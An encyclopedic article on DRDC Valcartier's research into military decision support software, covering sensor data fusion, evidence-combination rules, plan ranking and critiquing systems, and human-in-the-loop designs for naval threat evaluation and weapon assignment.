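# DRDC Valcartier's research on AI for command, control and intelligence

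## The Valcartier centre and its research on combining sensor data, from the 1990s to 2011

The Valcartier Research Centre is a military research laboratory at Canadian Forces Base Valcartier, near Quebec City. It belongs to Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the science organisation of Canada's Department of National Defence, and works for the navy, the army, the air force and the special operations forces. Since the 1990s, some of its staff have built and tested software for military command that combines sensor data, ranks threats, compares plans and helps intelligence analysts. The work on sensor data matured first, and much of the other work depends on it, because a program cannot rank threats without some estimate of what objects are present.

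Canada set up the laboratory in 1945 as the Canadian Armament Research and Development Establishment to keep its wartime research teams in the country. For two decades the laboratory worked mainly on missiles, rockets and propellants. In 1969 it became the Defence Research Establishment Valcartier (DREV) and turned to smaller projects that the armed forces requested, including battlefield command systems. It kept that name until 1 April 2000, when it became part of the new DRDC agency. Command, control and intelligence is now one of nine teams at the centre, according to DRDC's *Research and development capabilities*; most of the others work on weapons, electro-optics and cyber security. Plans for a new main building listed nearly 500 employees, including 225 defence scientists, engineers and technologists.

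The centre publishes numbered reports and technical memoranda, which are listed in the federal publications catalogue. Companies working for it write contract reports, which carry a notice that the contractor alone is responsible for their technical validity. Its scientists also publish conference papers and journal articles, often with university or industry co-authors. Some material remains restricted, so the public record is incomplete, probably most of all on how the systems would perform against real weapons.

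### Basic terms

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and analysis of information about an area or an adversary. On a warship, both happen in the operations room, where a team watches radar and other sensors and keeps a record of every detected object. A track is the record of one object's position, motion and likely identity. The tactical picture consists of all the tracks and what the team knows about them.

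A decision support system informs, proposes or criticises decisions that a person is responsible for. These systems differ in how much they leave to that person. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and takes it only after someone approves, as when a defensive gun waits for an officer's consent to fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless someone intervenes, so the gun fires unless the officer stops it. Human-factors researchers also use "human-in-the-loop trial" to mean any test in which real operators use the equipment.

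### From sensor reports to a tactical picture

Information fusion combines data from several sources into one estimate of what is there and what it is doing. A ship needs it because each sensor has gaps. Radar measures where an object is but reveals little about what it is. An electronic support measures (ESM) receiver picks up the object's own radar emissions, which can reveal its type, but usually gives only a direction. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded question that friendly craft answer, but the lack of an answer proves little. In *State of the art in local area sensor data fusion*, a survey of DREV's naval research, Roy, Bossé and Des Groseilliers (1995) gave two reasons for fusing such data on board: it reduces the volume of information the ship has to manage, and it exploits particular combinations of data.

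*Optimization of the Multi-Source Data Fusion System* (Shahbazian, Baril and Duquet, 1999) describes a prototype for the Canadian Patrol Frigate, the Halifax class, that illustrates these steps clearly. Lockheed Martin Canada built the prototype and collaborated with DREV on its underlying software framework. The program first stores incoming reports and aligns them, using the ship's navigation data to put them in a common frame of reference. It then extrapolates each existing track to the time of the new report and computes a statistical distance between the two. It discards pairs that are too far apart, a step called gating. From the remaining pairs, it assigns each report to a track. The simplest method chooses the nearest track. A report that fits no track starts a new one.

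Once it has matched a report to a track, the program updates the track's position and speed with a Kalman filter. In one dimension the rule is:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the prediction is uncertain and low when the sensor is noisy, so the estimate moves further towards more reliable measurements. A separate step updates the identity. Track management then maintains the list of tracks, and the result goes to the rest of the ship's command system.

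Gating took the most computing time. The program has to compare reports with tracks pair by pair, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the comparisons. On a 450 MHz Pentium processor, a simulated 100-second scenario with 200 targets took about 272 seconds to process. Shahbazian and colleagues cut that to about 85 seconds, mainly by tracking in x-y coordinates instead of range and bearing and by simplifying the matrix arithmetic, so the program could keep up with events on average. These tests all used simulated data. The team planned to use recordings made at sea next and expected some of the algorithms to behave differently on them.

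In July 2006, three Valcartier scientists, Bossé, Guitouni and Valin, presented a general account of information fusion systems at a conference in Florence. *An Essay to Characterise Information Fusion Systems* treats the fusion engine as a function f that turns an input I into an output O under given controls C and goals G. The controls include background knowledge, such as a database of known ships and aircraft. The goals are the questions that a decision-maker wants answered. Inputs and outputs each have a quality, such as a confidence level between 0 and 1. The three call their representation "sometimes naïve", but it makes clear that good sensors do not guarantee a good answer if the database is wrong or the question is badly put.

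They also proposed properties that a fusion function should have. The order in which sensor reports arrive should not change the answer. If all sensors agree, the output should match them, and an additional source that supports a conclusion should strengthen it. Users should have some estimate of how often the function errs, perhaps from benchmark problems. Bossé and colleagues added two practical demands, ease of use and transparency, meaning that someone can explain and reproduce a result. Their reason was that an officer who may destroy a target based on a fused identity needs to know how much confidence it merits.

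### Combining evidence about identity

Combining sensor data on a ship's identity is harder than combining data on its position, where measurements can be weighted by their precision and averaged. Suppose an ESM receiver detects a type of radar that a dozen ships carry. Ordinary probability requires assigning a probability to each ship, even where the evidence does not separate them. In Dempster-Shafer theory, or evidence theory, belief can be assigned to a whole set of possibilities, with the rest left on "unknown".

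DREV took up this approach in the 1990s. *Data fusion of multiple-sensors attribute information for target-identity estimation* (Simard, Couture and Bosse, 1996) applied a Dempster-Shafer algorithm to a benchmark scenario. *Fusion of imaging and nonimaging sensor information for airborne surveillance* (Valin, Jouan and Bosse, 1999) described a testbed that combined radar images with ESM, IFF and ordinary radar data on a maritime patrol aircraft. The testbed's databases covered over 140 platforms. By 2006 the centre's database covered about 2,200 ships, submarines and aircraft.

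Dempster's rule is the theory's method for combining two independent sources. An invented example shows how it works. A contact is either a frigate or a merchant ship. Sensor 1 puts 0.7 of its belief on "frigate" and 0.3 on "unknown". Sensor 2 puts 0.6 on "merchant ship" and 0.4 on "unknown". The rule multiplies every statement of the first sensor by every statement of the second:

| | Sensor 2: merchant ship (0.6) | Sensor 2: unknown (0.4) |
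|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1: frigate (0.7) | contradiction: 0.42 | frigate: 0.28 |
| Sensor 1: unknown (0.3) | merchant ship: 0.18 | unknown: 0.12 |

The contact cannot be both a frigate and a merchant ship, so the 0.42 in the first cell supports nothing. This value is the degree of conflict, K. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other values by 1 − K, here 0.58, so that they add up to 1. The result is about 0.48 for frigate, 0.31 for merchant ship and 0.21 for unknown.

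Because of that division, anyone who sees only the final numbers cannot tell that the sensors contradicted each other on almost half of the total, and the problem gets worse as K grows. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, a paper by Florea, Dezert and colleagues with two Valcartier co-authors, works through a well-known case that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised in 1979. One source assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C, and the other assigns 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C. The conflict is 0.99. Multiplication leaves only C, with 0.01, and the division raises this to 1. The result is that C is certain, although both sources rated it unlikely.

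Defenders of the rule reply that such cases misuse it, because the analyst should first discount an unreliable source by moving part of its belief to "unknown". In the frigate example, halving sensor 2's belief in a merchant ship to 0.3 lowers the conflict to 0.21 and raises the belief in a frigate to about 0.62. Florea and colleagues answered that nobody can tell beforehand whether the sources in a real-time military system will conflict, or measure the reliability of an expert facing a situation for the first time. Their reply is stronger for human reports than for a radar with years of test records.

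Other rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule adds it to "unknown", which in the example leaves 0.28 for frigate, 0.18 for merchant ship and 0.54 for unknown. Proportional conflict redistribution, one of two rules that Florea and colleagues put forward, returns the conflict to the hypotheses that caused it, in proportion to the belief behind each. That gives about 0.51 for frigate, 0.37 for merchant ship and 0.12 for unknown. The three rules would therefore give an officer quite different answers from the same evidence. Dempster's rule has the advantage that the order of the reports doesn't affect the result. Yager's rule needs extra bookkeeping to achieve this.

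In a simulated test, Florea and colleagues fed 25 ESM reports, each with a 30 per cent chance of error, to a program choosing among 135 possible targets. Dempster's rule and the three alternatives all identified the right target. But Dempster's rule was overconfident, giving that target almost all the credibility although another in the database differed from it by only one emitter. The alternatives still treated the second target as a plausible candidate. The test used one randomly generated sequence, which is weak evidence for ranking the rules. Dempster-Shafer reasoning did better in tests on two constructed scenarios for the CP-140 Aurora patrol aircraft, where it withstood countermeasures, wrongly matched reports and wrong classifications in all but the worst cases.

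Later work used this kind of recognition to evaluate threats. Rhéaume (2013), in *C3MAAD*, wrote a threat evaluation algorithm that deals mostly with anti-ship missiles. Trained AI models came after that, for instance in JAWS, a sensor suite that DRDC has tried out with army users.

### What operators were to do: the COMDAT project

Early fusion testbeds mostly excluded operators. DREV and the Dutch laboratory TNO-FEL developed one, Joint-FACET, in the late 1990s to compare fusion methods for their countries' frigates. It computed the tactical picture without operator feedback. The question of how operators would use fusion arose in COMDAT (Command Decision Aiding Technology), which ran from June 2000 to March 2007 and aimed to bring the existing fusion research to the Halifax class. COMDAT was a technology demonstration project, in which DRDC builds a prototype in a limited time and shows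 it to military users without promising to field it. DRDC Toronto, a sister laboratory, and its contractor Humansystems did the human-factors work.

Matthews, Rehak and McFadden (2007) summed up that work in *Final Report on Human Factors Research*. Researchers had interviewed navy specialists and traced, step by step, how a frigate's crew recognises aircraft and ships. They found no situation in which Dempster-Shafer reasoning, in the form planned for the demonstrator, would improve the normal handling of a single contact. Operators relied on context and on how the contact behaved. They had difficulty linking an intercepted radar signal to the right track and weighing information that did not come from a sensor. The algorithm might still help a crew that was overloaded or looking elsewhere. The study analysed interviews and timelines and did not compare crews working with and without the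 aid, but it suggests that combining data mathematically was not the crew's main difficulty.

Before COMDAT, DRDC Toronto had commissioned interviews with eight pairs of experienced operations room officers, who lead the team below the ship's captain. According to the interviews, these officers mainly managed the room, relying on the warfare teams to build the picture and stepping in when a team could not cope. Matthews and colleagues concluded that the fusion planned for the demonstrator, which dealt mainly with individual objects, would help the teams more than it would help the officer in charge.

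In response, Humansystems designed a way of working called "Operator-As-Input", in which operators supplied evidence themselves. Operators could enter information that the fusion software had no means of detecting, such as something they knew from a radio call or a visual sighting. They could then see how the proposed identities changed, and undo the entry if the result made no sense. Meanwhile, the software would keep processing the sensor data without the operator's input, and could show the contrary evidence if its own assessment clearly differed. Sharing an assessment between a person and software in this way is called mixed initiative.

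The design let the software write a contact's course and speed directly into the ship's command system, but a proposed identity generally still had to go through an operator, who could accept it or report it up the chain of command first. Operators could choose to automate some identifications in particular circumstances, which would bring the arrangement closer to a human on the loop for those contacts. The designers were conservative because they wanted crews to trust the aid and expected any increase in automation to come with experience.

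Navy specialists reviewed the design twice and gave it moderate to strong support, but they were judging a proposed interface whose fusion functions did not exist in the COMDAT demonstrator. A 2004 trial plan began with simple software checks, continued with a walk-through by specialists, and ended with full teams working through a scenario in real time while researchers recorded their performance. The researchers had already drawn a baseline of crew performance from training records for comparison, but the full-team trial never took place because the project's emphasis changed. The human-factors programme ended without showing whether fusion made a frigate's crew faster or more accurate, although its other results informed the mid-life upgrade of the Halifax-class operations room.

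### Army intelligence: TIF and ACTIF

An army project that had begun earlier routinely dealt with context and fragmentary reports, which were hard for the naval algorithms to use. Reports reach a field headquarters out of order and in many formats. Some are wrong, and the enemy may have planted others. The Tactical Information Fusion (TIF) demonstrator helped intelligence staff at brigade and division level assemble these reports into a picture of the enemy's location, strength and intent.

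Defence R&D Canada's 2002 fact sheet *Tactical Information Fusion* explains that TIF followed the existing division of labour. A collator received, annotated and stored messages, and the software automatically routed those in the proper format. Intelligence analysts reviewed the facts in their own fields and drew conclusions, which a senior analyst combined into a master picture. The software showed how a new report confirmed or contradicted the current view and could search databases of doctrine and past events for corroboration, but people judged what the report was worth. Staff could always backtrack if later information overturned something they had accepted, which mattered in operations lasting many days, where each shift inherits the previous one's conclusions.

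Unlike the COMDAT design, TIF went through exercises with its intended users. From 1992 the centre tried it in laboratory experiments, command-post exercises and field trials, including the large Rite Complex 95, where officers liked being able to watch the battle unfold minute by minute. This account comes from the laboratory's fact sheet about its own product, so it is probably favourable, and it gives no figures on accuracy, time saved or reports missed. Defence R&D Canada did acknowledge that the trials had taught both developers and soldiers about the "difficulties and pitfalls" of automating intelligence work.

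A successor, Advanced Concepts on Tactical Information Fusion (ACTIF), started in 1995 and included TIF as a component. It drew on a NATO fusion demonstrator and was to connect with an air force battle management system that Valcartier had also developed. The plan extended the tools to peacekeeping, internal security and low-level conflict.

### Several ships and aircraft at once

On a single frigate, all the sensor data can be sent to one computer for fusion. A search along Canada's coasts may involve ships, patrol aircraft, helicopters and drones, whose radio links cannot carry all the data their sensors collect. Each platform therefore has to fuse its own data and share only a selection. Sharing creates a new source of error, because an aircraft may send its estimate to a ship and later receive it back as part of the ship's own. A fusion rule that requires independent sources, such as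 Dempster's, then counts the same observation twice. In 2006, Bossé and colleagues listed such correlations between sources among the open problems and noted that the allies could not yet combine their tracks of merchant shipping.

Valcartier studied these problems with INFORM Lab, a simulation testbed that it created with the company MDA, using algorithms from several universities. The simulated platforms carried radars and infrared cameras and worked under a hierarchy of command nodes. The simulation started from ready-made tracks so that researchers could concentrate on the higher-level problems of interpreting groups of tracks and deciding where to send the aircraft next. One platform's findings altered the routes of the others. Researchers could compare control strategies, from platforms searching independently to a single centre directing them all.

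*Multi-platform information fusion and management (UAV, CPF, CP-140)* (Valin, 2011) is the final report of the research project, which drew on lessons from COMDAT and from an airborne fusion project of 2004 to 2007. It records simulation tests of fusion and planning algorithms under changing network limits and environmental conditions. In one scenario, searchers looked for people in need of rescue, who behave in ways that make them easier to find. In the other, smugglers hid among many ships and used various methods of deceit. The crews who would have to work with a picture assembled from several ships and aircraft did not take part in the tests.

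## Software that compares and criticises commanders' plans, from 2000 to 2011

In the Canadian Forces' operational planning process, staff officers study the problem, draft usually three to five courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out a mission, and compare them for the commander. The plans differ in ways that have no common unit, such as cost and danger to a crew. Around 2000, Valcartier was working on two kinds of software to support this process, both of which leave the choice to the commander. Ranking software puts the staff's plans in order, and a critiquing system looks for faults in a plan that the user has proposed.

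### Ranking plans in CASAP

The Commander's Advisory System for Airspace Protection (CASAP) was a prototype for the air force's operations centre. Valcartier's scientists developed it with the command staff of Fighter Group Headquarters in North Bay, Ontario. CASAP's scenario was a peacetime airspace violation by drug smugglers. Routine air operations follow established procedures, but an unexpected intrusion may need a new plan, and several officers may draft and assess options at once.

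An officer describes the intrusion and can search for similar past events. The staff then draft plans or adapt old ones, stating which aircraft go where and when. Unlike an automated planner such as Valcartier's CORALS, CASAP does not write the plans itself. Once there are enough plans, it notifies the commander and ranks them. The commander announces a choice or asks for more options.

CASAP scores each plan on 14 criteria in five groups. Three concern flexibility, or how well the plan could adapt to new tasks, new locations or a change in the adversary's plan. Three concern the complexity of operations, logistics and command. One concerns sustainability, based on how long aircraft can stay on station, and another, cost, concerns the optimum use of resources. The other six concern risk: gaps in radar or radio coverage, loss of personnel, collateral damage, confrontation, unreliable equipment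 and tired crews. A commander who weighted all 14 equally would put 43 per cent of the total weight on risk.

To combine these measures, CASAP uses multi-criteria decision aid, a family of methods for weighing criteria that conflict and have no common unit. Bélanger and Martel (2006), in *Explanations for a Decision Support System Based on MCDA*, set out the procedure, PAMSSEM. For each pair of plans, it calculates the support for the statement that A is at least as good as B:

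support(A, B) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Each c is 1 if A matches or beats B on that criterion, or trails by no more than an "indifference threshold", the largest gap that the decision-maker considers unimportant. It is 0 if A trails by at least a larger "preference threshold", and between 0 and 1 for gaps between the two thresholds. The method never has to add dollars to hours, because it compares A and B on one criterion at a time.

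The procedure also accepts rough or incomplete information. Staff who are unsure of a value can enter several possible values, with a probability for each. On a graded scale with more than three levels, a plan that is one level behind gets half credit. Bélanger and Martel admitted that subtracting grades this way is invalid under measurement theory, but considered it acceptable for their purpose.

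An invented comparison shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the commander regards half an hour on station as unimportant, and the other differences are large enough to count fully:

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan | Weights, commander 1 | Weights, commander 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible locations covered (out of 10) | 8 | 5 | A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cost (thousands of dollars) | 90 | 40 | B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
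| Time on station (hours) | 4.0 | 4.2 | neither | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With commander 1's weights, A's support is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so A ranks first. With commander 2's weights, A's support is 0.5 and B's is 0.7, so B ranks first, even though the plans and the smugglers are the same.

The decision-maker set the weights and thresholds. An analyst had derived the 14 criteria from the staff's work, and Bélanger and Martel expected each commander to weight them differently according to the situation and the goal. CASAP could show how stable a ranking was when the weights changed, and users could try other thresholds. But the ranking could not settle a disagreement between officers about priorities.

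A weighted sum can also hide one very bad score, such as when a plan does well on most criteria but would probably cause deaths. Decision-makers can therefore set a veto threshold on a criterion. As a plan's shortfall grows from the preference threshold to the veto threshold, a discordance value D rises from 0 to 1. The procedure multiplies the plan's support by 1 − D³, so support falls to zero at the veto threshold, however good the plan is otherwise. Each plan's final score is its total support against the other plans minus their total support against it.

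### Explaining a ranking

Prospective users said they needed explanations of the rankings. Those who knew the method wanted to see the intermediate results. The others had little interest in the arithmetic and wanted to know why the ranking was the best compromise. For them, Bélanger and Martel designed an interface with three questions: why a plan is first, why a plan is last, and why one plan is ahead of another.

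The program answers by inserting the relevant criteria and weights into prewritten sentences. It lists the criteria that favour each plan, compares their combined weights, and checks whether a threshold or veto affected the result. If none of this explains the plans' order, it replies that there is no simple justification and refers the user to the display for experts.

Bélanger and Martel illustrated this with three plans and three criteria, weighted 0.33, 0.13 and 0.54. If the user asks why plan 2 is ahead of plan 1, the program's answer is that plan 1 cannot be considered as good as plan 2, because plan 2's lead on the first criterion exceeds the veto threshold. If asked why plan 3 is ahead of plan 2, its answer is that the criterion favouring plan 3 has a weight of 0.54, while the two favouring plan 2 together have 0.46.

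The second answer is misleading. Plan 3 is so far behind plan 2 on the first criterion that the discordance adjustment cuts plan 3's support from 0.54 to 0.38, while plan 2 keeps its 0.46. Plan 2 therefore wins the direct comparison. Plan 3 comes first overall only because it beats plan 1 by 0.87 to 0.13. Plan 1 is the worst of the three, but if the staff deleted it, plan 2 would move into first place. Bélanger and Martel noted that adding or removing a plan can change the scores, and that the justifications for novices were not completely reliable, but the sentences shown to the user include neither point.

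The explanations also cover only the ranking, not the scores behind it, so they would not reveal that an officer had badly underestimated a risk. Bélanger and Martel had not formally tested them with users. Non-specialists who commented on them found the sentences much easier to understand than the tables and diagrams, but the two wrote that they still did not know whether that was enough. They wanted to improve the explanations before testing them, because poor ones might make users distrust the ranking as well.

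### Critics that respond to the user's plan

When software ranks plans, the commander has to judge its advice. A critiquing system, or critic, instead takes a description of the problem and the user's own solution, and returns comments on that solution. Irandoust's Valcartier report *Critiquing systems for decision support* (2006) surveyed such programs to prepare for work on military planning.

A comparative critic solves the problem itself and reports any important differences from the user's solution. This works badly where very different solutions can be equally good, as in much military planning, because the critic may flag a sound plan only because it differs from its own. An analytical critic checks the user's solution against rules and constraints without producing its own. It can be useful even with incomplete knowledge, just as a spelling checker can find mistakes in a letter it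 could not have written.

*Supporting Critical Thinking with Critiquing Systems in Military C2 Environments* (Irandoust and Boury-Brisset, 2005) proposed two software critics for military planners. A generic critic would check whether the staff had followed the planning procedure, met the requirements of the mission order and respected mandatory constraints. An experiential critic would retrieve similar past cases and lessons learned. Critics could also present questions before the work began, such as whether the objective was the right one.

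Irandoust gave several reasons why critics leave decision control with the user. People held responsible for a decision are reluctant to accept a solution they did not help work out. Doctors using ONCOCIN, a program that recommended treatments, complained about having to override it, so its designers let the doctor propose a treatment first and had the program comment only on significant differences. Users who do the work themselves may also stay more alert. In an experiment by Guerlain and colleagues, practitioners identified antibodies either with a program that did the task for them or with one that criticised their work. Where the program's knowledge was adequate, the results did not differ significantly. In a case the program could not handle properly, misdiagnoses rose by 29 per cent among users of the automated version.

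Critics may also expose bias. Planners tend to look for evidence that supports the plan they have chosen (confirmation bias), and they give too much weight to what they remember most vividly. Specialists in attack helicopters, for example, most readily imagine damage from enemy attack helicopters. In Barry Silverman's study of probability problems, 4 per cent of the control group's answers were correct. With critics that responded only to wrong answers, the figure was 69 per cent after the third critique. With explanations before the task as well, it was 100 per cent.

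These results come from medicine and textbook-style problems with known answers, so they are weak evidence that a critic would improve a military plan, which rarely has one right answer. The claim about decision control also needs qualifying, because although users make the final decision, the software can have a good deal of influence on how they reach it. In another study that Irandoust cited, designers anticipated what would trigger the critic and sometimes changed their work to avoid triggering it. Silverman's remedy for stubborn errors, a "director", temporarily takes control from users and leads them through the correct calculation while they enter data.

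Irandoust acknowledged other weaknesses. A critic that comments continuously can break the user's concentration, while one that waits for a request may come too late, when the plan is already hard to change. Some doctors rejected comments they could see were relevant. In command and control, events run on without a break, so the program also has to infer which problem the user is working on. The literature did not make clear which kinds of task suit critics, but Irandoust suggested those in which a solution has to satisfy many constraints.

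Irandoust and Boury-Brisset recommended using critics in training. They doubted that commanders would examine their own reasoning under stress and time pressure. In a classroom, interruptions would matter less and officers would probably be more open to other views. They hoped the habit would carry over to real operations, which is plausible but would need testing.

### COPlanS and COP 21 in a multinational trial

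The Collaborative Operations Planning System (COPlanS) combined plan comparison with other tools for staff working in different places. Officers could sketch plans on a map, coordinate timing and resources, compare the options and produce a briefing for the commander. According to DRDC Valcartier's fact sheet *COPlanS*, the software also documented the process and could replay the steps leading to a decision.

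Canada tried an early prototype of COPlanS in 2003 at the Joint Warrior Interoperability Demonstration, an annual US-led event for testing command systems with allies, and a fuller version in 2004. *The Role of the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Demonstration in the Canadian Forces* (Villeneuve, Funk and Wheaton, 2005) reports on the 2004 trial. Nineteen players took part at seven sites in five countries. Most were experienced military staff, and most were Canadian. Observers watched them work, and a 14-question survey covered, among other things, how COPlanS compared with existing tools.

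The players thought that COPlanS improved their awareness of the situation, kept the staff better synchronised, gave more structure to the choice of a plan and somewhat improved the quality of decisions. But they did not find that it sped up planning or improved the plans, and it made little difference to how well they could develop plans with staff at other sites. Some found it too complex. Many of the complaints were about the training, the scenario and the shortage of planning time, so the trial may not have been a fair test of the software. The findings also rested largely on the players' opinions, so the trial did not show how the same staff would have performed without COPlanS. Villeneuve and colleagues recommended further development before any operational use.

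The same event was used to test the portal from Common Operational Picture 21st Century (COP 21), a technology demonstration project led by Valcartier. DRDC Valcartier's *COP 21 TD* (2006) lists the problems the project addressed, including information overload and data scattered across separate systems. The portal gave staff one point of access to many sources, which they could arrange in "portfolios" of documents, maps and other views.

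Thirty-five military users at 12 sites in six countries tried the portal and answered a 45-question survey at the end of each of two weeks. They believed it improved their awareness of the situation, and it stayed available throughout. However, the portfolios became disorganised during each week, and staff outside Ottawa criticised their training because the online service meant to deliver it had failed. Villeneuve and colleagues recommended fielding the portal after modifications. The project ended in 2005, and its main contractor, xwave, developed the ideas into a commercial product, according to the trade magazine Vanguard.

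### JCDS 21

The next project, Joint Command Decision Support for the 21st Century (JCDS 21), combined information sharing and planning for complex operations within Canada. In November 2007, the Department of National Defence (2007) announced a contract worth up to $10 million with Fujitsu Consulting to build a testbed over two years, with options until 2011. The partners included xwave.

*Joint Command Decision Support System*, by Guitouni, Bélanger and Wood, described the tools, which included a new command portal and programs that found relevant documents and experts, tracked supplies and equipment, and monitored a plan as it was carried out so that staff could repair it. One set of planning tools, OPP-ADS, was meant to save time by starting from plans prepared in advance. Bélanger, Pageau and Guitouni explained in *Concepts to support the operational planning process* that staff could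 store contingency plans and quickly adapt them to a specific situation. In related work on air operations, Hunter, Happe and Dutkiewicz built a prototype that represented plans in a form that software could check. *Dynamic Plan Management in the Context of a Recognized Air Picture* (2007) demonstrated the prototype on a combat search-and-rescue example and concluded that more detailed analysis of plans would need further development.

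The final JCDS 21 experiment, held from 20 to 24 October 2008, was meant to determine whether the integrated tools supported urgent decisions, improved shared awareness in the command post and helped people work together, including with outside organisations. Participants rated COPlanS and the other applications for completeness, correctness, timeliness and clarity. Guitouni and colleagues concluded that users accepted the technologies and found them effective.

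That conclusion needs some caution. Of the 50 participants, only 17 came from the armed forces or parts of the department outside DRDC. Nineteen worked for DRDC and 12 were contractors. The published charts do not separate the ratings by group. They compare one day of the experiment with the next, not with a command post working without the tools. They record what participants thought of the applications but do not measure whether decisions became faster or better.

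Breton (2011) set out lessons from the project's experiments, demonstrations and training events in a 134-page report, *Joint command decision support for the 21st century technology demonstration project*. Work on planning aids for the air force also continued. Greenley, Pronovost and colleagues (2010) wrote a contract report for Valcartier, *Identification of Decision Support Concepts for the Planning of Air Force*, which proposed a system for turning standing contingency plans into operation plans at short notice. They recommended analysing the results of the COPlanS trials and checking the requirements with serving planning staff before defining the system in detail.

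## Threat ranking and ship-defence planning, from 1998 to 2020

The crew of a warship under missile attack may have a minute or less to decide what to do, while staff officers comparing plans usually have hours or days. From the late 1990s, Valcartier worked on software for two linked decisions that such a crew makes, threat evaluation and weapon assignment, which navies abbreviate to TEWA. Threat evaluation ranks non-friendly objects by their intent, capability and opportunity to do harm. Weapon assignment determines which of the ship's defences to use against which threat. Both start from the tracks that operators and fusion software produce, so a mistake about a track's identity carries over into the ranking and the plan.

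### Dividing the work between operator and machine

In *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, Chalmers (1998) acknowledged that DREV had not considered the operator's role in detail when developing its earlier algorithms for naval command. The report examined how decisions might be divided between the crew and a new system for the Halifax class.

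Chalmers was particularly concerned with operations near a coast, where land clutter degrades the sensors, civilian ships and aircraft crowd the area, and an attack can come with little warning. A crew may be hit if it hesitates, or may kill people who posed no threat if it reacts too fast. Chalmers cited as an example the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

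The report contrasts prostheses, which take over the operator's reasoning and supply the "correct" decision, with tools, which help operators with their own reasoning, for instance by doing slow scheduling calculations. Critics consider prostheses brittle because they do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Chalmers still saw a use for them when events overwhelm a crew, provided both designers and operators understand how the aid's own performance declines in such conditions. Another concern was the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people who stop making decisions lose track of the situation and eventually lose skill, so they are badly placed to take over if the automation fails.

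Chalmers then described five modes of operation:

| Mode | Operator's part | System's part |
|---|---|---|
| Silent/manual | Decides and acts | None |
| Informative | Decides and acts, and can adjust the support | Supplies information |
| Cooperative | Shares decisions and actions with the system | Shares decisions and actions with the operator |
| Automatic | Can ask for information and influence the system | Decides and acts |
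| Independent | None | Decides and acts without consulting anyone |

The operator would choose the mode, which would stay in force until the operator changed it. The scheme somewhat resembled what Canada's frigates already had for threat evaluation and weapons assignment (TEWA).

When the operator and the system share a decision in cooperative mode, one of them needs the power to override the other. Chalmers described two possible protocols for when the operator has this power. The operator either must approve actions before the system takes them (a human in the loop) or can veto them (a human on the loop).

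Chalmers also considered letting the computer reallocate tasks as the workload changed, but operators would then have to keep track of how the tasks were divided. Alternatively, operators could approve in advance the conditions under which the system could make a particular type of decision for them. All these arrangements depend on trust. Citing work by Muir, Chalmers wrote that operators need a basis for judging an aid, so that they neither overestimate nor underestimate what it can do.

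### Threat scores that the operator can change

A Valcartier study of threat evaluation found several limitations in the command systems of the navy's frigates and destroyers. The centre responded with the Advanced Threat Assessment Capability (ATAC), a prototype meant to make automation transparent to its users. DRDC's *Advanced Threat Assessment Capability (ATAC)* (2003) shows the prototype's display after the operator has selected the track of a missile from a shore battery.

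The display shows intent on a scale from "assist" to "kill" and capability on a scale from "low" to "super". It also shows two threat scores side by side, the one the software calculated and the one currently in use. In the picture, both are 8.5. The operator can change the current score with "Modify" and restore the calculated one with "Use Calc Value". A graph of the score over time marks the missile's launch and its descent to just above the sea, so the operator can see which events accompanied a change in the score.

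This is roughly the reverse of a critiquing system, because the software makes the assessment and the operator corrects it. Showing both values lets others on the ship who use the same picture see that someone has overruled the software, and by how much. But checking and changing a score takes time, so the control is probably most useful before an attack, while there are few suspicious contacts and their intent is still unclear. DRDC reported a successful demonstration of the prototype but gave no results on whether operators corrected the right scores.

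ATAC became the foundation for a larger technology demonstration project, Force Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment. DRDC's *Force TEWA* (2003) set out a five-year plan starting in April 2003. The project would first demonstrate missile defence aids on a single ship, then aids that ships in a task group could use together. The plan also included experiments in the laboratory and at sea, and studies of operators' trust in automation, team decisions and how people infer hostile intent.

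INCOMMANDS (Innovative Naval Combat Management Decision Support), another technology demonstration project, focused on the command team of a Halifax-class frigate. It aimed to improve the team's awareness of the situation and make its decisions faster and more accurate. DRDC Toronto wrote the project's design guide, *INCOMMANDS TDP* (McFadden, 2009), which combined display rules from COMDAT, the earlier fusion project, with new guidelines for decision aids, including sections on keeping operators "in control" and "in the loop". The guide also recommended ways to test an aid, covering speed, accuracy, workload, fatigue, situation awareness and trust.

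The project built a laboratory with a simulated frigate, simulated attackers and new displays for threat evaluation and weapon planning. A person at a flight simulator could fly one of the attacking aircraft, which made the attacks less predictable than scripted ones. Researchers tested the threat-ranking algorithms there on both simulated and real data.

### How CORALS plans a defence

The laboratory also ran CORALS (Combat Resource Allocation Support), a program that plans a frigate's defence against several anti-ship missiles at once. *Decision Support Tool for Anti-Ship Missile Defence Operations* (Benaskeur, Irandoust and colleagues, 2011) explained why a crew might need it. Earlier studies had found that experienced operators respond efficiently to threats that arrive one after another. When many arrive together or in quick succession, operators fall back on intuition and preset rules,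 and beyond a certain number of targets their decisions get worse.

Planning is difficult partly because a ship's defences affect each other. A ship has few fire-control radars, and each can guide weapons against only one target at a time. Benaskeur (2009), in *Combat Resource Management (11bm) Applied Research Project (ARP)*, gave two further examples involving chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. Chaff can obstruct the ship's own fire-control radar, but it works better in combination with jamming than their separate success rates suggest. If chaff succeeds with probability p₁ and jamming with probability p₂, and the two had no effect on each other, both would fail with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), but in combination they fail less often.

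A planner therefore has to choose what to use against each target, when to use it, and how to coordinate the actions. Most earlier methods only paired weapons with targets. Even that simpler problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed to find the best answer can grow extremely fast as the number of weapons and targets increases.

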